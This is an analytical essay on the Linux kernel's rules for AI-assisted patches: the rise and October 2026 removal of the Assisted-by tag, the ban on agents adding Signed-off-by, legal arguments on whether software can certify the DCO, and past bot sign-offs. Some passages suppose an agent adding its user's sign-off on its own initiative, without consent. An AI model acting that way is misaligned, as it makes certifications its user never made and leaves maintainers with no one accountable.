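The group then discussed how contributors should disclose their tools. Levin asked whether an Assisted-by tag should be compulsory for every tool or only for LLMs. Cook no longer minded which tag the group chose, as long as somebody told him what to write. Torvalds replied that no tag was needed, since people could mention the tool in the text of the patch message. Ryabitsev suggested putting it below the three dashes, where notes for reviewers go, but Arnd Bergmann wanted it in the permanent message. Torvalds told them they were overthinking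 it. He wanted kernel developers to encourage disclosure without strict rules on how to do it, and to see what worked.

Ted Ts'o pointed out that some people would lie, but Dan Williams thought a disclosure rule would still show that the community valued transparency. Levin said an advantage of AI tools was that they follow instructions, so they would comply if the documentation asked for disclosure.

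At the end, Levin promised a documentation patch with a request that LLM tools add Assisted-by, and said he would not try to enforce it.

### Two drafts and three dates

Later in December, Levin's first draft added 33 lines to the kernel's README. *[PATCH] README* already contained the ban and its justification in the words the documentation still uses. Corbet questioned only the guidance's location. He expected it to grow until it dominated a file "intended for humans", and proposed a separate page with a pointer from the README.

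Levin sent the second draft on December 23. He moved the text to its own page and replaced a general sentence about the submitter's responsibility with the four duties. He kept the wording that agents "MUST NOT" add a sign-off and that contributions "should" include Assisted-by, so the first rule remained stricter than the second. Corbet (2025) approved the draft three hours later.

Writers have given several dates for the rule because the patch has several. The commit is dated December 23, 2025, when Levin sent it, because Git keeps the author's date however long a patch waits. A mirror of Torvalds's source code lists Levin as the author and Corbet as the committer. Corbet committed the patch to his documentation tree in early January, but it was not yet in the official kernel. The rule became part of Linux on February 10, 2026, when Torvalds merged it. The French site Developpez.com dates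 the rule to January in *Les responsables de maintenance Linux peuvent soumettre du code généré par l'IA* (2026), while much of the English-language press dates it to the release of Linux 7.0 in April. CNX Software's *Linux 7.0 Release* (2026) put the new page at the top of its list of notable changes.

Levin wrote in the commit message that the guidance follows "the consensus reached at the 2025 Maintainers Summit". That is a fair description of the sign-off rule, but it overstates the agreement on the tag, because Torvalds had told the meeting that no tag was necessary.

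### Assisted-by in practice

In its first version, the tag named the AI tool, the model and any specialised analysis programs, as in this example from the documentation:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Contributors were to leave out ordinary tools such as compilers and editors. The kernel's general guide to submitting patches also had a section on the tag, for anyone who had used "any sort of advanced coding tool".

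Developers are supposed to run their patches through a script called checkpatch, which looks for mistakes in style and format, but at first it did not recognize the new tag. On March 10 Bart Van Assche (2026) reported that checkpatch flagged the tag. The script treated it as non-standard and then rejected the model's name as an invalid email address, as Levin explained in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, his fix for the problem. Until that fix, submitters who used the tag to disclose AI use got an error message they could have avoided by leaving the tag out.

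On July 1 Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Like Kicinski a year earlier, he thought model names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. Ts'o, quoted in Chehab (2026), had a more practical reason: some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public.

The proposal quickly reopened the larger question of whether to keep the rule. Corbet counted 706 commits with the tag in 7.2-rc1, the first test version of Linux 7.2, or about 5% of the total. He thought kernel developers should either seriously enforce the rule or drop it, because "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful".

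Brauner (2026) soon went further than his own patch. On July 2 he wrote that there should be no general rule, and that each part of the kernel could ask for whatever disclosure its maintainers wanted. He did not want to chase people in his own area for disclosure. If the information mostly helps reviewers decide how closely to examine a patch, he saw no reason to keep it permanently in the commit history.

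Babka, who had asked for a policy in 2025, now argued that nobody could enforce this one. Submitters can deny having used an AI, he said, and even a patch with every sign of AI use is not proof. The rule therefore penalises only people who disclose their use, "so obviously they won't". He wanted to drop the tag and let maintainers put off anything they thought looked like careless AI output, without fearing criticism for it.

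Pinchart saw a penalty for failing to disclose as well. Kernel development runs largely on trust, and contributors who hide something they were told to disclose can expect maintainers to be stricter with them or to turn them away. Stoakes (2026) had told a submitter this when he thought the evidence against them was overwhelming, but other developers disagreed with him, and the argument was long and draining. Stoakes wanted clear confirmation that a maintainer may act this way. I think this penalty is the best argument for a disclosure rule that nobody can enforce.

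On the same day, Jeff Layton posted a patch to remove the requirement. He wrote that not everyone followed it, that the data was "flawed at best", and that it wasn't clear why anyone was collecting it. In an exchange quoted by Pinchart (2026), Stoakes objected that every kernel rule is broken by some people, and asked whether the project should therefore drop them all. According to another reply to Layton, the kernel's guidelines for tool-generated content would still call for disclosure even without the tag.

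The smaller change prevailed for the time being. Brauner was still pressing for his patch three weeks later, according to Layton (2026), and on July 22 Corbet posted it again with a tidier message. Corbet wrote in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026) that he was nervous about applying the patch because he did not think setting this sort of policy was his role. He also reported that at least one maintainer was deleting Assisted-by lines from patches before accepting them, which accounts for some of the missing tags, and asked whether the shorter tag would be enough to end the practice.

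By August, the Linux kernel documentation for the next release had the short form, according to a copy from that month. Cook had changed his mind in 2025 because a tag would let developers find all the patches from one particular tool. The short form doesn't allow this, because "LLM" doesn't identify a tool.

### The October 2026 decision

In September Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for the unusual size of a test version of Linux 7.3. In *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, Constantin (2026) remarked that the kernel already had a tag that could be used to check this properly. But so many people left the tag out that it could have shown, at best, the minimum amount of AI use.

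The maintainers decided to drop the requirement in October. LWN reported on their discussion, and LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post very critical of the decision, quotes the report at length. The maintainers still wanted to know how a patch had been made, but agreed that the permanent history did not need to record it. They suggested putting this information in the cover letter, as Ryabitsev had in July 2025.

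Torvalds's view had changed since Tokyo. He told the meeting that he had spent months trying an LLM on a separate project and had first used one on the kernel the week before, to revise an old patch. He no longer wanted to work without one. It had taken him six months to set the tool up so that it stopped giving bad responses, and he thought each developer had to go through that process individually. He also said it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute.

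Levin, who had introduced the Assisted-by tag, sent the patch to remove it on October 9. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports his finding that Linux 7.3 had 18,533 non-merge commits up to its seventh test version, about 10% of them with the tag. Developers believed that actual AI use was much wider. Many contributors had never heard of the requirement and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers could learn nothing from a missing tag. Kroah-Hartman, who had earlier wanted to keep the tag, supported removing it.

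The share of tagged commits was about twice what Corbet had found in July. More developers may have been using AI, or more of those who used it may have been disclosing it. The tag was a flawed measure of AI use because either change could raise the share.

Pinchart objected that the kernel still needed clear expectations about AI use, even if some contributors chose not to meet them. In 2025 he had thought a tag would help with copyright problems, but by July 2026 he saw little value in Assisted-by and wanted submitters to disclose AI use somewhere outside the commit history. He pointed to Kubernetes, a project for managing software across many computers, which requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids Assisted-by lines.

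Torvalds answered that he did not understand "this whole idiotic concept of 'don't use AI for X'". He added sarcastically that perhaps the kernel project should also forbid compilers and make developers write assembly code to prove that they know what their programs do. He expected people to do their best and understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) quotes him calling a ban on AI "utterly stupid".

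This is a good argument against banning a tool, but it doesn't do much against a request for disclosure, since a developer can be free to use an LLM and still have to mention it. Babka made a stronger case for removal in July, arguing that the rule was impossible to enforce and put honest contributors at a disadvantage.

### What the documentation says now

Linuxiac noted on October 16 that nobody had merged Levin's patch yet, and ten days later *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат* (Antipov, 2026) still described the change as upcoming. By early November the attribution section was gone from the page on AI coding assistants, presumably because of Levin's patch. The page had also gained the procedure for agents that look for bugs, which developers added between the April release and August. That procedure repeats the ban on sign-offs.

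| Version of the page | Sign-off by an AI | Assisted-by | Bug-fixing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0, April 2026 | Forbidden | Requested, with tool and model | None |
| August and September 2026 | Forbidden | Requested, as "LLM" | Included |
| Early November 2026 | Forbidden | No section on it | Included |

None of the patches that shortened or removed the disclosure tag changed the ban on AI sign-offs. One likely reason is that the ban doesn't disadvantage anyone. A person has to sign every patch anyway, and a submitter gains nothing by adding an agent's sign-off. Disclosing AI use, however, can hurt a submitter, because a reviewer may treat the patch with more suspicion or leave it until last.

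Slashdot's headline overstates the change. According to Linuxiac, the separate guidelines for tool-generated content did not change, and contributors should still disclose such tools under them. They no longer have to do so in a fixed form in the commit.

### What the sign-off now has to do alone

While the tag was in force, a commit for AI-written code could record both that an LLM had helped and who was responsible for the result. Now it usually records only who is responsible. If Maria Keller, the invented developer from the network-card example, submits her agent's fix today without an Assisted-by line, the commit looks exactly like one for code she wrote herself.

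Anyone who later wants to know how the code was written has to ask her or search the mailing-list archives for her cover letter, much as developers once searched them to answer SCO. They will learn about the AI from the letter only if she mentioned it there.

The kernel has probably not lost much. A search for the tag would have missed most AI-written patches, and since the summer it could not have identified those written by a particular model. If a court ruled against one model, as Rostedt imagined in Tokyo, the short tag would have given developers a long and incomplete list of patches to ask about. Reviewers lose more, at least if submitters don't use the cover letter. Rostedt would have looked harder at the patch for Linux 6.15 if he had known AI was involved, and Levin could still send it with the same commit message under today's rules.

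A maintainer who suspects that a submitter has not read an AI's code can no longer point to a missing tag. They can still ask questions about the patch, refuse it if the answers are poor, and hold the submitter to the sign-off. Holding the submitter to it only works if the submitter personally made the certification. An agent can write the code, the description and every other tag, so the sign-off may be the only line in the commit that a person had to decide to add.

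## Why can an AI system not make the certification itself?

An AI system can't certify the DCO because a certification only works if someone can be held to it, and a computer program isn't a legal person. However, the law does let a program sign things for the person using it, so the kernel project needs a further reason for its stricter rule that an agent may not add the Signed-off-by line even in a developer's name.

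The policy contains neither reason. When Levin sent the final wording in December 2025, he asserted that only humans can "legally certify" the DCO, and nobody in the email thread asked why. His July 2025 draft came closer to an explanation by describing the tag as a human developer's legal certification of their right to submit the code. Cook replied that this was fine.

The certificate's text and the way kernel developers use it suggest an argument in five steps:

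1. A certificate is a statement by someone who can be held to it, and an AI system is not a legal person.
2. The signer vouches for a right to submit the code, and an AI system has no rights.
3. The signer speaks from knowledge of where the code came from.
4. Someone has to be reachable if a question comes up years later.
5. Clause (c) of the DCO lets a maintainer rely on a certificate only if it comes from "some other person".

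The strongest argument is that an AI system is not a legal person. The arguments about knowledge and reachability are weaker because they would also count against many human signers.

### Someone to hold to the statement

Suppose Maria Keller, the fictional developer with the network-card patch, certifies code she copied from a former employer. The employer can sue her, and the maintainers can refuse her patches from then on. If "PatchAgent" had certified the same code, the employer could not sue it. The maintainers could refuse its patches, but its user could get around that the same day by renaming it.

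A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Human beings, companies and governments are all legal persons. Capacity determines which rights and duties a legal person can take on by their own act. A child, for example, is a legal person but usually can't make a binding contract. An AI system is not a legal person, so the question of its capacity doesn't arise.

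The word "agent" causes some confusion here. In law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, under that person's control, and can bind the principal by those acts. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law and the standard American account, requires both parties to be persons and to consent to the arrangement.

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, because it can't hold rights or owe duties. It is an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability for harm an employee causes while on a "frolic" of their own, but the user of a malfunctioning program has no such defence, even if nobody could have foreseen the malfunction.

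DeMott also points out that the law requires little of an agent beyond being a person. For example, a minor can bind an adult principal to a contract that the minor could not make alone. An AI system is therefore excluded because it is not a person, and a more capable model would be excluded for the same reason. A legislature could change this rule. Maritime law already treats ships as liable in some cases, although people still have to appoint the ship's lawyer.

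American legislation on electronic commerce draws the same line. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It has three definitions that matter here:

- An "electronic agent" is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without an individual's review.
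- A "person" is an individual, a company, a government body or "any other legal or commercial entity".
- An "electronic signature" is a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record".

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has almost identical definitions. Under both statutes, "Signed-off-by: PatchAgent" can't be the program's own signature. At most it could be Keller's, if she meant the line to stand for her.

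The commissioners who drafted UETA called an electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own". They added that AI might one day let programs learn from experience and write their own instructions, and that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to take account of this. Today's coding agents are probably close to what they had in mind. But a broader definition of "electronic agent" would not make programs "persons", which UETA defines separately.

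The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) came to the same result more recently, in a 2024 model law on automated contracting written with modern AI in view. The law expressly covers systems with unpredictable output. According to the guide for legislators published with it, automated systems are "tools with no independent will or legal personality", and their output belongs to persons and never to the system itself (UNCITRAL, 2025).

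An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that the law should change to treat sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents of their users, mainly to protect the users and the people who deal with them. Even then, an AI system could not certify anything on its own behalf. It would be signing for its user, who would be bound by the certification.

This step in the argument is therefore sound, but it supports a slightly different rule from the policy's. These texts distinguish persons from tools, and companies count as persons, so "only humans" is stricter than the law requires.

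### The right to submit

Under clauses (a) and (b), the signer certifies that they have the right to submit the work. If an AI agent signs as itself, that statement is false even when the code is free for anyone to use, because an AI agent can't hold rights.

Many human signers don't own the code they sign off on, so lack of ownership isn't why an agent can't sign. Laurent Pinchart (2025), in *What about trust?*, corrected a reader who thought that a sign-off implied authorship. Whether anyone holds copyright in AI-written code is a separate problem.

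An agent could get round the wording by vouching for someone else's right, for example by stating "my user has the right to submit this". People often make such statements, as when a release manager signs off a company's code and relies on the company's rights. But if the release manager is wrong, a person has made a false statement, whereas if an agent is wrong, no person has, unless the statement was really the user's. The argument from rights therefore shows that the certificate's wording doesn't fit an AI, but otherwise adds little to the argument from legal personhood.

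### Knowledge of where the code came from

An agent can know a lot about a patch's origin. Its session log may list every file it opened and every command it ran. If Keller was asleep while the agent worked, the log records more about that work than she knows. Neither she nor the agent can tell which code in the model's training data influenced the result. A maintainer who relies on clause (c) may know nothing about a patch's origin except who sent it. Disqualifying signers for not knowing a patch's origin would therefore rule out some of the people who sign now.

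Keller does know some things that the agent doesn't, such as whether her employer lets her publish code and whether the example file she gave the agent came from a customer under a confidentiality agreement. But she could tell the agent, or it could ask her. This difference will shrink as companies give agents access to more of their records.

A better argument rests on the words "to the best of my knowledge" in clause (b). If an agent adds the line, it is unclear whose knowledge those words refer to. UNCITRAL's drafters faced a similar problem, because contract law sometimes depends on what a party knew or intended, and an automated system has no mind to examine. One suggestion was to infer the user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation. The drafters couldn't agree on a general rule and left the matter to judges.

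The American commissioners were more confident about intention. They wrote that when machines make a contract, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine." This works well for buying goods, because a shop owner can decide in January to order a hundred widgets whenever stock runs low, and each later order carries out that decision.

Advance authorization works much less well for a certificate of origin. In January, Keller can agree to be bound by whatever her agent submits that year, but she can't know then where the code in a June patch will come from. If the agent signs in June and she hasn't looked at the patch, she may well be responsible for the statement, but the maintainers learn nothing from her about where the code came from. This is a good reason to want a person involved at the time of signing, though it concerns evidence, not legal status.

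### Reaching the signer later

Torvalds wanted a sign-off to identify somebody developers could "check back with". An agent's session ends when the work is done, and its vendor may withdraw the model within a year or two. The same product name then refers to a different model, which has no memory of the patch. Kernel code lasts much longer. During the SCO dispute, Torvalds had to account for code that was more than a decade old.

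Human signers can also become unreachable, because they change jobs, abandon email addresses and die. A company that kept complete session logs and answered letters about them for thirty years would be more useful than many human signers, and a log made at the time might be better evidence than anyone's memory. So this problem could be solved for AI systems. But a person or company would have to keep the archive and answer the letters. Developers would then be taking their questions to that person or company, who might as well have signed the patch in the first place.

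### "Some other person"

Suppose PatchAgent signs off its own fix and emails it to Priya Nair, the maintainer in the sensor example. She doesn't notice that the sender is a program, accepts the patch unchanged and signs it under clause (c). Her certificate is false, because no other person gave her the patch. She then passes it to the maintainer above her, who also signs under clause (c). His certificate is true, at least on its face, because he received the patch from Nair, who is a person and did certify it.

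The commit now has three sign-offs, but no person has vouched for where the code came from. Anyone who checks only the sign-off before their own sees nothing wrong.

Part of the obstacle is the certificate's wording. Torvalds wrote the clause about "some other person" in 2004, before LLMs were writing patches. The project has amended the certificate before and could change the phrase to "some other person or program". But this would only make the maintainers' certifications true, because the first certification in the chain would still come from a program that nobody can hold accountable for it.

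Nair can also take the patch properly by acting as the submitter, checking the code, and certifying clause (a) or (b) as the first human signer, provided that one of them is true. Pinchart noted in 2025 that developers were still debating whether LLM output fits either clause.

### Can an agent sign in its user's name?

So far the agent has signed as itself, but the best objection to the kernel's rule concerns an agent that signs as its user. Keller could tell her agent to fix the leak, commit the fix and sign it off as Maria Keller. On this view, she would have certified the DCO herself and used the agent only to write her signature.

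American law gives this objection a lot of support. In their comments on UETA, the commissioners describe three purchase orders. In the first, a person types her name in an email; in the second, her employee types it with her permission; and in the third, her computer automatically issues an order that includes her name when stock falls to a set level. All three orders and signatures are legally hers. The commissioners wanted to make sure nobody would attribute a record to the machine instead of the person who operates or programs it.

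She also doesn't have to read the order first. Under UETA, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and Massachusetts enacted the same words in *Section 14*. Under the U.S. Code, E-SIGN protects a contract or other record made by an electronic agent so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) likewise generally binds a party that uses an electronic agent to make a contract, whether or not the party reviewed the agent's actions. UNCITRAL's model law also attributes a system's action to the person who uses it, even if the outcome was unexpected.

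The objection is therefore right that the policy is probably wrong if "only humans can legally certify" means that a court would ignore any sign-off an agent had typed. It is safer to read the policy to mean that the agent itself never certifies anything, though its user might do so through the agent.

But an electronic signature also requires an intent to sign. Courts have disagreed about whether the letterhead on a company's fax was a signature, and according to the commissioners, the answer depended on whether the sender had meant it as one. Keller's intent is clear if she tells her agent to add her sign-off, but doubtful if she tells it only to fix the leak and it adds the line because every other commit has one.

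UNCITRAL offers legislators an optional rule for actions by a system that its user didn't expect. Under this rule, the other party to a contract can't rely on such an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A maintainer who receives Keller's patch can't tell whether she asked for the Signed-off-by line.

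It's also unclear whether the statutes apply to a sign-off. UETA covers transactions, meaning dealings between two or more persons, and leaves out one-sided acts such as making a will. A sign-off is a one-sided statement, which suggests that UETA doesn't cover it. But Keller makes the statement while offering code to others under a licence, and E-SIGN counts the licensing of intangible property as a transaction. The uncertainty may not matter much in practice, because the commissioners thought that the ordinary law for paper documents already gave the same answer in all three of their examples. UNCITRAL's model law applies only to contracts, so for a sign-off it is only an analogy.

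Notaries are perhaps a closer comparison than shopkeepers. When a law requires notarisation or an oath, UETA lets the authorised person sign electronically but doesn't relax the other requirements. In the commissioners' example, a buyer wants to email a notarised contract to a seller, and the notary must still be in the room with the buyer and confirm the buyer's identity. A sign-off isn't sworn, so these rules don't govern it. But people value a sign-off, like a notary's statement and unlike an order for widgets, because somebody is supposed to have checked something.

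Finally, the kernel project doesn't have to accept every signature that a court would. E-SIGN does not require private parties to accept electronic signatures (U.S. Code, 2011), and UNCITRAL's model law gives priority to the procedure that the parties to a contract have agreed on. The maintainers can insist for any good reason that a person add the line, even if the law doesn't require it, just as a bank can insist that a customer come to the branch.

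### What "git commit -s" does

Most developers never type a sign-off out in full. They give Git their name and address once, usually when they set up a computer, and Git stores both in a settings file. The first two commands here do this for Keller, and the third creates a commit:

```
git config --global user.name "Maria Keller"
git config --global user.email "maria.keller@example.org"
git commit -s -m "net: exampledrv: free the receive buffer when setup fails"
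```

The "-s" in the last command is short for "--signoff". Git reads the stored name and address and writes this line at the end of the message:

```
Signed-off-by: Maria Keller <maria.keller@example.org>
```

Git doesn't display the DCO, ask for a password or check who gave the command. An agent that works in Keller's account uses Keller's settings, so if it runs the third command, it produces an identical Signed-off-by line. Nobody can tell from the commit whether she or the agent ran the command.

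Git attaches no legal meaning to the Signed-off-by line. According to its documentation, the meaning of a sign-off "depends on the project" to which someone is contributing. In the kernel, the line stands for a certification, but writing the line and making the certification are separate acts. Someone writing a tutorial can include the line without certifying anything. A developer can also certify a patch and let someone else write the line, and in 2004 Torvalds was content for one developer to add another's sign-off with permission. An AI agent can write the line, but it can't make the certification.

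### Why agents may not even write the line

The ban in Levin's July 2025 draft was narrower. It prohibited coding assistants from adding a sign-off "pointing to themselves", although the next paragraph reserved the user's sign-off for the user. By December the ban covered every sign-off an agent might add, and Levin didn't explain the change. The developers of Git, who use the same certificate, have explained a very similar decision.

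Git's "-s" option adds a sign-off to a commit, but Git has no setting that applies the option to every commit, despite years of requests. In 2016 someone proposed a related setting for a command that applies patches from email. Eric Wong objected that a sign-off has "some sort of legal meaning" and that developers should decide on it patch by patch. In 2020 Junio Hamano, who maintains Git, rejected another proposal. Hamano (2020) wrote in *commit* that signing off is a conscious act and that automating it would weaken its legal meaning.

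The question came up again in December 2025, as summarized in Git Rev News' *Edition 131* (2026). Haller (2025), in *Would it make sense to add a commit.signOff config?*, thought it reasonable for users to want the line on all their commits. Hamano answered with an imaginary court case in which someone argues that X probably added the sign-off to a commit "by inertia" and never meant to certify anything. That argument becomes harder to rebut as Git offers more ways to add the line automatically.

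Hamano then added the refusal to Git's FAQ, a week before Levin sent his final wording to the kernel list. In *commit*, he explains that automatic sign-offs would make it easier to claim that the line was added "out of habit or by automation", without the committer's full awareness. The entry is about settings and doesn't mention AI, but the argument applies at least as well to agents, because a setting adds the line when a person makes a commit, while an agent can make the commit itself when the person is away.

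If the kernel project let agents write sign-offs, any signer who got into trouble could claim that the agent had added the line without asking, and nobody could disprove this from the commit. Because an agent's line looks the same as a person's, even people who had written their own could use this excuse. The ban can't stop an agent from running "git commit -s", but it weakens the excuse, because a developer who blames the agent is now admitting to having broken the project's rules.

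Another reason is that clause (d) is meant to get the signer's active consent to a permanent public record. If an agent adds the line on its own initiative, the user hasn't given that consent.

In *Add git config variable for signoff*, Prajwal S N (2022) argued for a setting that automates sign-offs. Only developers who regularly sign every commit would turn it on, and by doing so they would take "full responsibility" for the choice. Given how the law treats automated orders, this may well be right about responsibility, and a developer could say the same about an agent with standing instructions to sign. But the maintainers also want a sign-off to show that a person considered the particular patch, and a decision made months earlier can't show that.

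The ban makes it more likely that a person decided to sign, but it doesn't guarantee it. A developer who is used to typing "-s" may do it without thinking. Git also has one setting of the kind Hamano opposes, "format.signoff", which adds the line when a developer turns commits into emails. He calls it a "historical mistake". If Keller has it switched on, her agent can leave its commit unsigned, as the rule requires, and her sign-off will still appear when she prepares the email, whether or not she has read the code.

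### Could a company certify for its agent?

Several of the objections to an AI signer would not apply to a company. A company is a legal person, so others can sue it. It can own code and hold licences, and it may outlast the employees who wrote the patch. The commissioners mention in their comments on UETA that a firm's name on a fax can serve as a signature. A company might also count as "some other person" under clause (c), if a court read "person" as lawyers usually do. Legally, then, a company could probably certify that it has the right to submit what its AI agent wrote.

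The maintainers would have to be sure that the company had authorised the line. DeMott describes an American case from 2006, *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, which shows the difficulty. Albert Arillotta emailed CSX about buying old railway cars for scrap. His address ended in recoveryexpress.com because Recovery Express shared its office and email system with his own business. He dismantled and removed the cars and paid with a cheque for more than $115,000, which bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, arguing that the address made him look like its representative.

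The court disagreed, writing that if an email address were enough, any employee "down to the night watchman" could bind a company to the same contracts as its president. The company itself must have done something that makes it reasonable to believe in the person's authority. A sign-off from agent@example-networks.com would have the same weakness. Example Networks could fix this by publicly stating that it takes responsibility for every patch from that address, but the kernel project would then need to keep track of such statements. Torvalds declined a similar job in 2004, that of maintaining a store of certificates.

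A company's certificate also doesn't ensure that the signer knows enough about the patch to certify it. A company's knowledge is limited to what its employees know and what its records contain. If nobody at Example Networks has looked at the patch, the company is signing without knowing what it certifies, as Keller would be if she let her agent sign for her. An employee who has looked at the patch can sign it personally, which also gives the maintainers a name to write to. Kroah-Hartman refused shared company addresses for human developers in 2015, and it would be strange for the kernel to accept a company sign-off from software when it doesn't accept one from the company's staff.

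Requiring an employee's name doesn't necessarily free the employer of responsibility. UNCITRAL's guide notes that the person using an automated system may be acting for somebody else, and that ordinary agency law still applies. If Keller submits the patch as part of her job, her certification may bind her employer as well. The model law attributes an action to whoever uses the system to perform it, even if another company operates the system. Keller might have a claim against the AI vendor under her own contract with it, but she can't tell the maintainers that the vendor signed.

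## Have programs signed off kernel patches before?

At least one program has. In May 2022 a test robot at Intel emailed a kernel patch with its own name in the Signed-off-by line, and none of the developers who criticised the patch mentioned that line. Four years later Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that a tool cannot sign off on a patch and that this has "always been the case". The written instructions support him better than developers' past practice does. They called for a real name from 2006 to 2023, and clause (c) of the DCO has always required the previous signer to be a person.

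### Intel's test robot

Intel's kernel test robot, originally called the "kbuild test robot", compiles proposed kernel changes and emails the developers if something breaks. It also ran Coccinelle, a pattern-based rewriting tool, and mailed out the small patches that Coccinelle generated from fixed scripts, without an LLM.

The early patches carried a person's sign-off. Wu's *[PATCH] ASoC* (2015) changes a function in a sound driver to return "true" and "false" instead of 1 and 0. Its "Generated by" line names a Coccinelle script, and the sign-off is from Fengguang Wu, the Intel developer behind the robot. Mark Brown applied the patch a day later, as *ASoC* (2015) shows. In March 2018 the robot mailed a very similar patch, Wu's second *[PATCH] ASoC* (2018), which names Wu as both author and signer. The emails don't show whether Wu looked at the patches before the robot sent them.

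By May 2022 Wu's name no longer appeared. The kernel test robot's *[PATCH] ARM* (2022) lists the robot as author, reporter and signer, each time with a shared Intel address. Coccinelle had flagged a variable called "errata" in code for OMAP2, a family of ARM processors. The function set the variable to 0 and later returned it, and Coccinelle found nothing in between that changed it. The patch therefore deleted the variable and made the function return 0.

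Arnd Bergmann checked the patch and found that it was wrong. The function uses a macro, SET_DMA_ERRATA(), which expands before compilation into code that uses the variable. Without the variable, the file presumably wouldn't have compiled, and the robot's main job is to catch such failures. Tony Lindgren, another developer, replied that this false alarm "keeps popping up", and the two agreed that the macro should be removed. Russell King rejected the patch, writing "The analysis is wrong." The subject line also named the wrong processor family, and Bergmann guessed that a person had copied it from another patch.

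Dave Hansen then asked whether any humans looked at these patches before they went out. He asked if Intel could add human reviewers if there were none, or have them be a little more discerning if there were. Philip Li replied for Intel that the robot automatically sent patches for the kinds of warning the team trusted. He apologised and promised to add human analysis. Ard Biesheuvel wanted a special header in the emails so that he could filter them out. He objected to "automatic spambot patch generation" because it saved the operator's time by wasting reviewers' time, and he wrote that using a bot did not excuse anyone from the rules on preparing patches carefully. Li then promised that Intel would send patches only after a person had reviewed them.

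All these complaints were about the quality of the patch or about automatic sending. Nobody wrote that a robot can't sign, although several developers quoted the robot's sign-off in their replies. The sign-off broke the instructions of the time, which asked for a real name. Perhaps the developers didn't need a second reason to reject a patch that was plainly wrong. But if they had found a robot's sign-off shocking, one of them would probably have said so.

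It is unclear whether any maintainer merged a patch with the robot's own sign-off. If one did, that would show only that the maintainer overlooked the line or didn't mind it, not that the project allows such sign-offs.

Developers usually credited a robot with a different tag, Reported-by. Yang Li (2021), in *[-next] SoC*, fixed the same fault with 1 and 0 in another sound driver after a robot at the Chinese company Alibaba found it. The patch lists the robot in the Reported-by line and Yang Li in the Signed-off-by line, and the maintainers accepted it.

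### A proposal to let a bot sign

In July 2025 a kernel developer proposed on a mailing list that a bot should sign off some patches under its own name. The patches were for the stable kernels, older releases that still receive bug fixes. Sasha Levin helps maintain these kernels and uses an automated system, AUTOSEL, to pick suitable fixes from the current kernel. He had started using an LLM in this work, and the developer complained that he could not tell which emails were Levin's own words and which were the LLM's. The developer suggested using a separate address, "Autosel bot", for both the sender and the sign-off.

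He wanted the bot's name on the line as a label to warn readers about what they were looking at, and did not argue that a bot could certify anything.

The label would have done less damage here than on a new patch. A fix that reaches a stable kernel has already been through the main kernel, so its author and at least one maintainer have signed it, and the bot's line would have come after theirs. However, the bot's line would have hidden who decided that the fix belonged in the older release, and developers would need to ask that person if the fix caused trouble there.

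Levin's own draft guidelines, from the same month, did the opposite. They used a separate tag as the label and included no sign-off from the AI, and the kernel project adopted this approach.

### A human sign-off and a bot author

In May 2026 a person signed off on an AI-written patch, as the new rule required, but the patch still caused trouble because its author was a bot.

The bot was Google's syzbot, which sends the kernel unusual sequences of requests until something crashes, then reports the crash. By 2026 it was also using LLMs to write fixes. One fix concerned programs with several threads, which are strands of work that run in parallel. When such a program receives a signal to stop, the kernel marks every thread as due to stop. If one thread is starting a different program at that moment, the kernel kills the other threads and cancels the stop. But it cleared the mark only on the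 threads it was killing, not on the remaining one. The fix added one line to clear that mark too.

The first version, *[PATCH] signal*, lists two of Google's Gemini models under Assisted-by and has a sign-off from Aleksandr Nogikh, a Google developer. The email came from syzbot. Oleg Nesterov reviewed the patch, and Christian Brauner accepted it on the same day, May 21.

Nogikh then asked whether the patch had broken the rules. Kroah-Hartman had written under another syzbot patch that syzbot could not be the author, but Nogikh thought the documentation was not specific on this point. Brauner told him to submit the patch under his own name, as he would a change generated by Coccinelle or a simple script. Kroah-Hartman called the documentation "very clear" in the email where he wrote that a tool cannot sign off, because a person has to take legal and technical responsibility for a patch.

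That did not answer the question. As Nogikh pointed out, both syzbot patches already had a real person's sign-off. The page on AI coding assistants had a rule about who may sign but none about who may be the author, so Nogikh's confusion was reasonable. In his next reply, Kroah-Hartman explained the actual problem, which is that a patch like this is "authorless" and makes everyone who notices it wonder what has just broken.

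### Why the author has to sign

Git stores a commit's author in a separate field from the message that contains the tags. When a maintainer turns an emailed patch into a commit, Git normally copies the sender's name into that field. If the text of the email opens with a "From:" line, Git uses the name in that line instead. The author and the first signer can therefore be different.

If they are, the chain of sign-offs is usually missing its first link. Suppose that in the sensor example Ana Ruiz had posted her fix without signing it, and Tomas Berg had picked it up and added only his own sign-off. The commit would name Ruiz as author, but she would never have certified that she had the right to submit the code. Berg couldn't rely on clause (c), which requires that the person who gave him the patch had certified it. A maintainer who sees an author without a sign-off has good reason to stop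 and ask why.

When a patch's author is a program, nobody can add the missing author sign-off, because the program may not sign. The person who did sign might still have certified the patch properly under another clause, but the commit looks the same as one where a human author forgot to sign.

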